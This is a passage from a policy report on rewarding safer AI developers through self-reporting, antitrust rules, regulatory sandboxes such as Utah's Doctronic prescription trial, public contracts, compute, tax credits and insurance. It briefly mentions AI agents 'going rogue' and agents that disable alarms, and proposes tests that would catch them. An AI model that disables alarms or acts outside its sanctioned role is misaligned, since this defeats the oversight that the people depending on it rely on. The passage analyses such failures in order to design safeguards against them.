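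*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by the same researchers, examined which facilities kept their promises, using data on industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records. Self-reporting therefore seems to work better for companies that are already fairly responsible than for the ones regulators worry about most.

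For AI, this is a reason to reduce the fine for a disclosed fault but not the number of inspections. Some developers already publish their faults without any legal protection. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of misbehaving agents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Outsiders cannot tell from such reports whether the company left out something worse, but an inspector with access to its records could.

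### Can developers share what they learn?

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report risks to each other as well as to governments, with only those that contribute information receiving it from others. Cooperation between competitors also creates an antitrust risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages.

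The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Sharing a test that catches agents disabling alarms is unlikely to harm customers. Agreeing to delay new models is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled that safety did not justify suppressing competition.

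In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will probably need more evidence than public statements, since executives can favor the same policy without agreeing to act together. Even a weak suit could make company lawyers nervous about joint safety work.

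Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to issue and less open to abuse by companies that want to coordinate prices, but it does not bind courts or prevent private suits like the subscribers'. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, but Congress still added an exemption the following year.

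The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers a compromise. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture generally owe actual damages instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust case over it. Courts must also weigh the venture's benefits. These protections would suit a shared program for testing agents, but an agreement to delay new models would probably need explicit permission from Congress.

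## What do regulatory sandboxes offer, and what have they achieved?

A sandbox gives a company temporary relief from an existing rule that would otherwise restrict its product. In return, the company accepts limits on the trial and reports the results. Utah has the most active AI sandbox in the United States, used mainly by small companies with health care products. No frontier developer is among the named participants in the sandboxes described here. The strongest statistical evidence comes from finance, but it measures how much money companies raised, not whether their products were safe.

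### One company's path through Utah's sandbox

Doctronic, a health technology company, wanted its AI to renew prescriptions for patients who were already taking a drug. Doing this without a doctor's approval could have counted as unprofessional conduct. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company.

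Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires an applicant to show that it has the expertise to run the technology responsibly and enough money to meet its obligations. The product must offer substantial potential benefits that "may outweigh" the risks, and the applicant needs an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks. The trial must be suitably limited in size and length.

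The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the eight steps that health care applicants now go through. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets the office to discuss it. It then writes a second proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages. Outside clinical and technical experts review this proposal, and the company meets the office again. Next, the office tries to make a demonstration version of the product fail, and reads the company's privacy policy, customer terms and insurance policy. Finally, the two sides negotiate and sign an agreement, which the agency that regulates the field must also sign. The relief can be an exemption, a cap on penalties, time to fix violations, or a safe harbor for following the negotiated rules.

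Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases, each with less supervision than the last. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the AI proves safe, doctors check each renewal soon after the AI issues it, and eventually they check only a random sample.

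Originally, Doctronic could apply to leave the fully supervised phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the requirement is now 250 in each group of medications. This is an improvement, since a good record with blood pressure pills reveals little about antidepressants. But 250 is still a small sample for detecting rare harms. Even if none of the 250 renewals caused a serious injury, the state could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 1.2 percent. At a tenth of that rate, a million renewals would still cause about 1,200 serious injuries.

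The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests its AI accepted and denied and how often doctors agreed. Doctronic must also report complaints and any adverse health outcome it learns of. If it fails to meet its obligations and has no adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can take its usual enforcement action against the company.

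The agreement lasts 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. Either side can end it at any time for any reason. When it ends, the ordinary rules apply again, and Doctronic has 30 days to submit a final report covering any injuries and lawsuits. A participant that wants permanent relief has to persuade the legislature or the relevant agency to change the rule.

### What stays in force

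Doctronic's patients keep all their legal claims. Only the Division of Professional Licensing gives up a remedy, by agreeing not to enforce certain rules. Federal law still applies, as do state laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. The office also requires participants to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, and prohibits them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use.

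The relief could still slightly affect a malpractice suit, because a court might treat the state's permission as an excuse for breaking a safety statute. Even then, the patient could argue that the AI's decision was careless.

Texas protects participants in its sandbox from action by the attorney general and state agencies, but only for violations of rules that the state has waived. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), the state cannot waive the prohibitions in its AI act, such as the ban on systems that intentionally encourage crime. The program's text does not block private lawsuits.

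The EU's AI Act keeps its rules in force inside a sandbox, but under Article 57, a participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking them. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the regulators responsible for them took part and gave guidance. The participant remains liable for damage it causes to others, and the authority can stop the trial if it finds a significant risk that the participant cannot reduce.

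### How the four designs differ

| | Texas | Utah | EU AI Act | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a company gets | A trial without a state license, and no state penalties under waived rules | Negotiated relief from specific state rules | Guidance, and no fines if it follows that guidance in good faith | Waivers or changes to federal regulations |
| Who decides | The state's technology department and the agency that regulates the field | The AI office and the agency that regulates the field | A national authority | The White House science office, after the relevant agency's review |
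| Length of trial | 36 months, longer for good cause | 12 months, with up to two extensions | Set in each plan | Up to ten years |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January | In use | In force, with national sandboxes at different stages | Not enacted |

Utah's 2026 amendments also allow "joint interpretation agreements", which clarify how a rule applies to a product. These could help a company that is unsure whether it needs an exemption, and they preserve more of the public's protection than waiving a rule would.

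The Texas program has been slow to start. The technology department must set it up in consultation with a new AI council, but the state's chief information officer, Tony Sauerhoff, told the department's board in 2026 that appointments to the council were still pending. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reports this along with six trials that are part of a separate sandbox for government agencies. Arizona and Delaware have also created sandbox frameworks, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

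The EU act offers participants other benefits besides protection from fines. At the end of a trial, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that its product complies with the act. Regulators and outside certifiers must take the report into account favorably, so a well-run trial could get a high-risk product to market sooner. Article 58 generally makes access free for startups and other small companies, and Article 62 gives European ones priority. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects, under strict conditions. A small diagnostics company might value being able to reuse data more than the protection from fines.

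Some of these provisions also apply outside sandboxes. Articles 60 and 61 let companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions for up to six months, extendable once. Companies need an approved plan and generally the informed consent of the people involved, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 63 lets very small companies meet simplified versions of some quality management requirements.

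Each EU country was supposed to have at least one sandbox running by August 2, 2026, alone or jointly with other countries. Lawmakers moved to postpone that deadline in the same package that delayed the high-risk rules.

Sen. Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable up to four times. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how they would limit them. The agency that wrote the rule would review the application, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. If the agency missed its deadline, the office would presume it had no objection. In Utah, by contrast, no trial can start until the regulator signs.

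### What the trials have produced

At least seven companies or projects have received regulatory relief in Utah. ElizaChat, which offers mental health support to teenage students, signed the first agreement in December 2024. A dental project tests whether hygienists using AI can make certain diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions. The October 2026 expansion included Nolla Health, which treats mild acne, and Expect Fitness, which provides physical therapy exercises (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

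Doctronic has published the most detailed results. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with those recommendations 91 percent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious.

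The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers found ways a malicious user might exploit the system, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a doctor checked every prescription renewal, the results also could not show how much harm the AI would do by itself. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation and removed some drugs from the list of those eligible for renewal.

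ElizaChat's trial is the clearest example of a sandbox influencing a law. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the agreement gave the company 30 days to fix the problem if its app strayed into conversations that only a licensed therapist may conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* credits the agreement, along with discussions among interested groups, with helping shape Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots. But the law took effect only five months after ElizaChat signed, so legislators probably learned more from negotiating the safeguards than from any data on how well they worked.

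European sandboxes have mostly produced legal guidance. Spain started its sandbox before the EU required one, choosing 12 high-risk AI systems in April 2025 from fields such as employment, health care and biometrics. It used the sandbox to prepare 16 compliance guides, which it published that December. The guides could help hundreds of companies that never took part.

The UK's data protection regulator admitted ten projects to the first round of its sandbox in 2019. One later participant, Yoti, makes software that estimates a person's age from their face. The regulator concluded that the software did not use the image to identify anyone, so the stricter rules for biometric identification did not apply. Norway's data protection regulator chose four projects for its first round in 2021. One was a plan by the national welfare agency to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The regulator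 thought the agency had a legal basis for using such a model, but was less sure that the agency could train one on past claimants' records. Neither regulator exempted participants from data protection law, which suggests that companies will sometimes join just to get a clear answer about how the law applies.

### Why frontier developers have stayed out

A sandbox is of little use to a company unless a rule prevents something it wants to do. No American statute requires a license to release a general-purpose chatbot or coding agent, so the largest developers have little to ask Utah or Texas to waive. A sandbox would not have helped the developer in the vaccine case either, because no rule stopped it from selling its agent to a warehouse, and a sandbox would not have blocked the distributor's lawsuit.

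In Europe, a sandbox run by a national authority would probably not protect frontier developers from fines under the rules on general-purpose models, because the European Commission imposes those fines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an EU-level sandbox that would suit frontier developers better. It would include some products built by the same company as the underlying model.

An AI developer's product can enter a sandbox through a customer even if the developer does not take part. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology used Norway's sandbox to examine the privacy risks of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, without Microsoft as a participant.

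### Evidence from finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial companies in 2016 and admitted them in successive groups. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used this timing to estimate the sandbox's effect. They compared companies that had entered with similar companies that had not, including some that entered later. Including later entrants should reduce selection bias, because they also applied and were admitted.

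Companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering a sandbox, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. Cornelli and colleagues say funding rose partly because investors were reassured. Admission suggests that a regulator has looked at the company, and working with the regulator reduces uncertainty about the rules. However, companies might apply just as they become ready to raise money, which could explain some of the increase.

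None of these outcomes measures safety. If a participant raised 15 percent more and then sold customers a harmful loan, the extra money would still count as a benefit in the study. The findings suggest that admission is a reward for a startup, and that investors may treat it as a mark of quality whether or not it is a reliable one. Utah tries to limit this by stating that its agreements are not endorsements. Doctronic cannot mention its agreement in advertising or media without the office's written approval.

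### Deregulation or learning?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed their call in May. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to let the supervised phase continue, but it doesn't address concerns about later phases, when most of the savings would come from doctors checking less.

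Defenders reply that nobody learns anything from a ban. The Center for Data Innovation argues that a supervised trial lets the state measure access, safety and cost, and settles who is responsible before anyone gets hurt. Without an agreement, a pharmacist who filled a prescription renewed by an AI might be breaking the rules, because most pharmacy laws assume that a doctor personally approved the renewal.

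The defenders' argument is strongest when the regulator collects evidence that could lead it to say no. Utah partly meets this test because it publishes its agreements, checks companies' figures and can end a trial at any time. It also responded to the medical board, whose AI working group now reviews proposals. Texas requires quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback, but keeps sensitive information confidential and gives legislators mainly overall results. The SANDBOX Act looks much more like deregulation, because waivers could last ten years, far longer than most trials need, and a company could get one because an agency was slow to act.

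None of the four designs requires applicants to meet a fixed safety standard for admission. Texas asks for a plan to deal with adverse consequences, but its statute sets no minimum standard for the plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy scores proposals against a rubric, but a company does not need a favorable answer to every question, and the office will often accept a promise to add a safeguard later. The office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* tells the public that likely benefits must outweigh the risks, which is stricter than the statute's "may outweigh".

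Utah's safety requirements become more demanding after a company is admitted. In the acne trial, two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first. To move to weekly reviews after the fact, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95 percent of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. A serious adverse event sends the company back to full review. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall short of the 95 percent benchmark, although renewing a prescription and diagnosing acne are different tasks. Doctors are expensive, so a company saves money by proving its product is safe enough to need fewer of them. Few other rewards for AI developers depend so directly on measured performance.

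## Can contracts, computing power, money or insurance reward safer developers?

Governments can reward safer developers with contracts, computing power and money, but they usually hand these out for other reasons, such as buying cheaply, supporting university research or getting data centers built quickly. Private insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay when something goes wrong, although they avoid insuring the largest AI risks.

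| Reward | Must the developer meet a safety standard? | Who values it most |
|---|---|---|
| US federal contracts | Only indirectly, because agencies must test AI for high-impact uses | Companies that sell to government |
| California contracts | Vendors disclose and agencies assess risk | Companies that sell to government |
| South Korean contracts | No, but assessed products get priority | Sellers of high-impact AI |
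| CalCompute and the National AI Research Resource | No | Startups and academics |
| Federal land and faster permits | Security and testing duties under a 2025 order, since revoked | The largest developers |
| US research tax credit | No | Profitable companies |
| Insurance for AI products | Often, as a condition of cover | Startups with cautious customers |

### Conditions and preferences in public contracts

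An agency can make safety a condition of sale, which excludes every bidder that falls short, or a scoring preference, which gives safer bidders extra points. Suppose a state wants an AI agent to answer questions about welfare benefits, and the winning bidder would make a $5 million profit. A developer with a 25 percent chance of winning if it qualifies would spend up to $1.25 million to meet a condition of sale. If safety were a scoring preference instead, and good test results would raise the developer's chance from 25 to 40 percent, it would spend up to $750,000 to get them. The condition is the stronger incentive here, but it gives bidders no reason to exceed the minimum. A preference can keep rewarding improvement if better test results earn more points and price doesn't outweigh those points.

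US federal rules for buying and using AI mainly set conditions. Two White House budget office memos from April 2025 require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, and write contracts that allow for both. A vendor may have to supply evidence about its product, but the memos do not promise extra points for a safer one. The clearest preference in them is for American products. A December 2025 memo requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

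The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use, has turned some of this guidance into a standard clause. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. According to Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*, the draft gave the government a license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode vendors' safety policies. It also required a small company that resells a large developer's model to vouch for that developer's compliance, even if it had no power to negotiate with the developer.

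GSA retreated from the broad license in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June version dealt mainly with protecting government data. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to that version's "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then issued a final version, effective October 19, without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

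California's 2024 purchasing guidelines require bidders to disclose generative AI and require agencies to assess its risks. In March 2026 Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend new certifications, in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These certifications would be closer to a requirement to disclose safeguards than a requirement to achieve particular results.

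Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a government body buying AI for a high-impact use, such as health care or hiring, must give priority to products whose makers have assessed the effects on people's fundamental rights. The act gives similar priority to products with a safety and reliability certificate. It does not specify how many points or how much extra cost this priority is worth. Companies can carry out the rights assessment themselves, and it has no pass mark, so the preference may reward completing the assessment more than its result.

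### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government purchasing can also penalize a developer for its safeguards. In July 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits through the software or directly see how the department used Claude.

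That fall the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling Claude a danger to national security with treating it as essential.

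After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. In August the California court held that these measures unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. It noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also accepted that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

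A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on September 25 in a separate case about a broader 2018 law, ruling 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover the risk that a supplier might alter its product and deny the military a function, whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

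That exclusion remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. The department had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some civilian agencies, by contrast, were eager in June to use Anthropic's Mythos model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*).

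The Pentagon had a legitimate concern, since no military wants a supplier to decide which lawful operations its software will support. But it could have addressed that by buying from another supplier. Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales. The wider measures threatened far more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

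Other suppliers now have a reason not to ask for similar limits. Dean Ball and Fathom, both of whom had promoted rewards for certified developers, were among those who filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A law banning the two uses would solve the problem better than any contract, because no supplier could then win business by permitting them.

### Can public buying change the private market?

Government purchases would matter much more if private customers copied them. The best evidence comes from green buildings. Some California cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED certification, but did not require the same of private builders. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private builders followed, using data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008.

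They matched 26 cities that had adopted such a rule with 180 that had not. The matched cities had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses, a proxy for local enthusiasm about the environment. For each year a rule had been in place, private builders registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification than builders in the matched cities. That is roughly 30 percent of the 7.4 buildings the average city in the matched sample registered over the entire period. In neighboring cities without a rule, the increase was 0.15 buildings a year, or 12 percent of their average.

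The result for the adopting cities is less certain than these figures suggest. When Simcoe and Toffel looked at how registrations changed within each city after it adopted a rule, the increase was statistically significant among neighbors but no longer in the adopting cities. The neighbors' result is reassuring because their officials had no green building rule to promote, so favorable treatment by the local planning office is a less likely explanation.

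The rules seem to have worked by creating a supply of trained people. Architects and contractors may not train in a new standard until they expect customers, and builders may not adopt it until they can hire people who know it. A city's own projects provide the first customers. Adopting cities gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than matched cities, although that estimate was only marginally significant.

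AI testing companies could benefit in the same way. If federal agencies paid for outside tests of whether agents disable alarms, testing companies could hire specialists, and a warehouse owner could later use their services too. But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where the government is a small customer. Government accounted for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and its share of spending on frontier AI is probably much lower. They also counted registered buildings rather than energy saved.

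They also warn that if a purchasing rule sets a sharp cutoff, suppliers that would have done better may settle just above it. This danger applies directly to AI, and the large developer in the worked example did the same when it was offered immunity.

### Public computing power and data

CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster in California. At a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Sen. Scott Wiener said it would support research into safe AI and give startups, researchers and community groups access to computing power. Gov. Newsom vetoed a bill that included the plan that year, but SB 53 revived it in 2025. SB 53 only creates a group to plan the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, and only if the legislature provides money. The cluster is supposed to promote safe and ethical AI, but the law does not require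 its users to meet a safety standard.

The National AI Research Resource began as a federal pilot in January 2024. It gives American researchers and teachers computing time, datasets and AI models, some of them donated by companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. Its first call for proposals focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This focus rewards people who study safety, but applicants do not have to show that their own systems are safe.

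Neither program has much to offer the richest developers, which build or rent far larger clusters and in some cases are the donors, but computing time could influence a small developer. In the worked example, the small developer could not pay for most of the harm it might cause, so it preferred no care to standard care, though by only $10 million. An offer of $15 million in computing time if it took standard care would change its decision. The large developer would have no reason to become less careful, because the offer would not change its liability. Someone would need to check that the small developer was taking standard care, or it could accept the computing time and fake the care.

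Public data could work in the same way. A hospital system might give a diagnostics startup access to anonymized scans only if the startup agreed to outside testing. Existing conditions on public data mostly protect people's privacy rather than ensure that the finished product is safe.

### Land and permits

The largest developers need sites and electricity for their data centers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "special compute zones" where companies would get faster permits in return for stronger security. Stronger security could prevent thieves or foreign governments from stealing a dangerous model, but it would do little to prevent harm when ordinary customers use the model.

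President Biden tried a similar trade on January 14, 2025. Executive Order 14141 told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three federal sites for large AI data centers. Companies would pay for construction and bring enough clean power to match their needs. They would also have to meet security requirements and evaluate the national security implications of models they developed there. In exchange, they would get a lease and help with permits.

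Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had built a data center under it. The replacement order offers faster permits, and possibly loans, grants or tax incentives, to data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or qualify in other ways. Unlike the revoked order, it does not require the data centers' users to test AI models for safety. The Energy Department still offered land at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

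A future administration could restore the duty, but if it covered only models trained on federal land, a developer could train its riskiest model elsewhere. A company will promise a lot to get a permit, but once it has the permit, the government has little left to withhold. A lease preserves more of the government's leverage because it can last for decades and a data center is very hard to move.

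### Grants, prizes and tax credits

Grants are the simplest way to pay for safety work that a company would not fund itself. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million program of alignment research in 2025. Recipients must do the research, and anyone can use what they publish, but AI developers do not have to. Grants therefore work best for shared tools, such as a public test of whether AI agents disable alarms.

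A prize pays only for results. In August 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that repair software, with $4 million for the winner. In the final round the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, and fixed 43 of them. The judges could score this work without inspecting anyone's management procedures. Prizes suit problems with a clear test, but they cannot reward a developer for avoiding a catastrophe that was unlikely to happen in any one year.

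Tax credits could reach many more companies. The US research credit already covers some safety research, but on the same terms as research that makes models more capable. Under the simplified method, a company generally gets a credit of 14 percent of the amount by which its qualifying research spending exceeds half its recent average. Routine quality testing doesn't qualify, so the credit might exclude some of the checks that would make a product safer.

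A dedicated credit for safety spending would do better in the worked example. A 30 percent credit would cut the cost of standard care from $40 million to $28 million. The small developer's expected cost with standard care would then be $58 million, slightly less than the $60 million it expects to lose by taking no care. The large developer would still take high care, but the government would pay it $24 million for care it would have taken anyway, and pay the small developer only $12 million. A startup without profits may also owe no tax, in which case the government would have to pay the credit in cash.

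Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and other institutions included a credit of this kind in a model AI law, first published in 2023. It would let AI developers and providers deduct part of the cost of specialized safety equipment from their taxes. The draft has no legal force. The proposed credit resembles an existing Chinese one for environmental and workplace safety equipment, which lets companies deduct 10 percent of the purchase price from their tax bill.

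Subsidies for factory equipment are easy to verify because an inspector can see whether a chimney has a filter. AI safety work is harder to verify because it consists mostly of staff time and computing, and the same chips can test a model or train a more powerful one. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to label ordinary development as safety work. Requiring companies to publish test results to receive the credit would at least give outsiders something to check. As drafted, the credit depends on spending on safety rather than meeting a standard.

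### Insurance

An insurer can reward a careful developer with a lower premium, a higher coverage limit or cover that others would not get. As the worked example showed, this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. The insurer might ask how often the developer tests its agents, who can shut them down, and whether a human approves risky actions.

Some insurers already do this for ordinary AI products. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured companies against AI that performs worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian startup, began offering AI liability cover in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London, and assesses a system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, ties insurance to its own safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, without government involvement. To be certified,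 a company must pass an outside audit, and its agents must be retested at least every three months.

A certificate can be worth more to a startup than the insurance itself. A bank that is nervous about an AI agent may buy the agent once someone else has tested it and agreed to pay for certain failures. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it has a reason to be strict that a certifier paid only by fees does not. But an insurer that earns fees from certification and covers only small losses may have less reason to be strict than it advertises.

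Other insurers have chosen to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business policy. If the distributor in the vaccine case also sued the warehouse, and the warehouse's general liability policy had such an exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay. An exclusion doesn't reward safety, because it applies equally to careful and careless companies. It may still help indirectly by pushing companies toward specialist insurers that ask about testing.

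Insurance is hardest to get for the largest possible harms. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure lower. Even $300 million would cover 3 percent of the $10 billion accident in the worked example. The insurer pays nothing above its limit, so it has no reason to reward care that would only reduce losses beyond that point.

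Insurers struggle to price a catastrophe partly because they cannot learn from experience. Suppose they don't know whether a developer has a 2 percent or a 0.3 percent chance of causing the $10 billion accident each year. The fair annual premium is $200 million at 2 percent and $30 million at 0.3 percent. Ten years without an accident would hardly help them tell which is right, because the riskier developer has an 82 percent chance of such a record and the safer one a 97 percent chance. The developer would also be selling completely different models by then.

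AI can also cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and would rarely pay more than $120 million. But if the businesses all use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The average payout is still $100 million, but the insurer could easily go bankrupt.

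The United States spreads the cost of major nuclear accidents across the industry. Private insurers generally cover the first $500 million, and a pool funded by all the reactor operators pays the next layer of losses. Something similar could work for frontier AI, but each developer's contribution would have to depend on how safe it was. Otherwise, careless developers would get cheap cover at their rivals' expense. Participation would also have to be compulsory, because developers that couldn't pay for a disaster have less reason to insure against one.

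## Did rewards for compliance improve safety in other industries?

A reward can get companies to do the specific thing that earns it, but it is less clear that this makes anyone safer. An exemption for encrypted data led American hospitals to install encryption software, yet those hospitals then seem to have had more publicized data breaches. Membership in the chemical industry's safety program probably reduced accidents but did not reduce pollution.

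Because companies usually choose whether to join these schemes, the most informative studies compare companies that could get a reward with similar companies that could not.

### Encryption and data breaches

By 2008, most US states required companies to notify customers whose personal data they had lost. Many of these laws excused companies that had encrypted the data so that only someone with a key could read it, which spared them the expense and embarrassment of notifying thousands of people. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, tested the effect of this exemption at 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008.

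Some states' notification laws gave a blanket exemption for encrypted data, even if a thief also got the key. In those states, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after it. In states whose laws had no blanket exemption, it rose only from 50 to 54 percent. After adjusting for other differences, Miller and Tucker estimate that the exemption raised adoption by about 11 percentage points. The exemption made no visible difference in states whose notification laws did not cover hospitals, which suggests that it caused the increase elsewhere.

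Miller and Tucker estimate that installing encryption because of the exemption raised a hospital's chance of a publicized breach by about 1.5 percentage points. In an average year, about 1.9 percent of hospitals had one. The increase came mainly from lost equipment and fraud by insiders. Miller and Tucker suspect that hospitals and their staff grew careless because they thought encryption had solved the problem. In 2006, for example, a thief in Detroit stole a laptop with records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's vehicle. The records were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the laptop.

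The finding on adoption is convincing, but the one on breaches is weaker. An increase of 1.5 points is suspiciously large when the average is 1.9. The survey asked hospitals only whether they used encryption, not how much of their data it covered. Losing encrypted data should also do less harm than losing readable data, so total harm might have fallen even as breaches rose. On the other hand, hospitals with an exemption had less reason to disclose a loss, which should have made their breaches look rarer. And in all nine cases where news stories mentioned a consumer lawsuit, the hospital had already adopted encryption.

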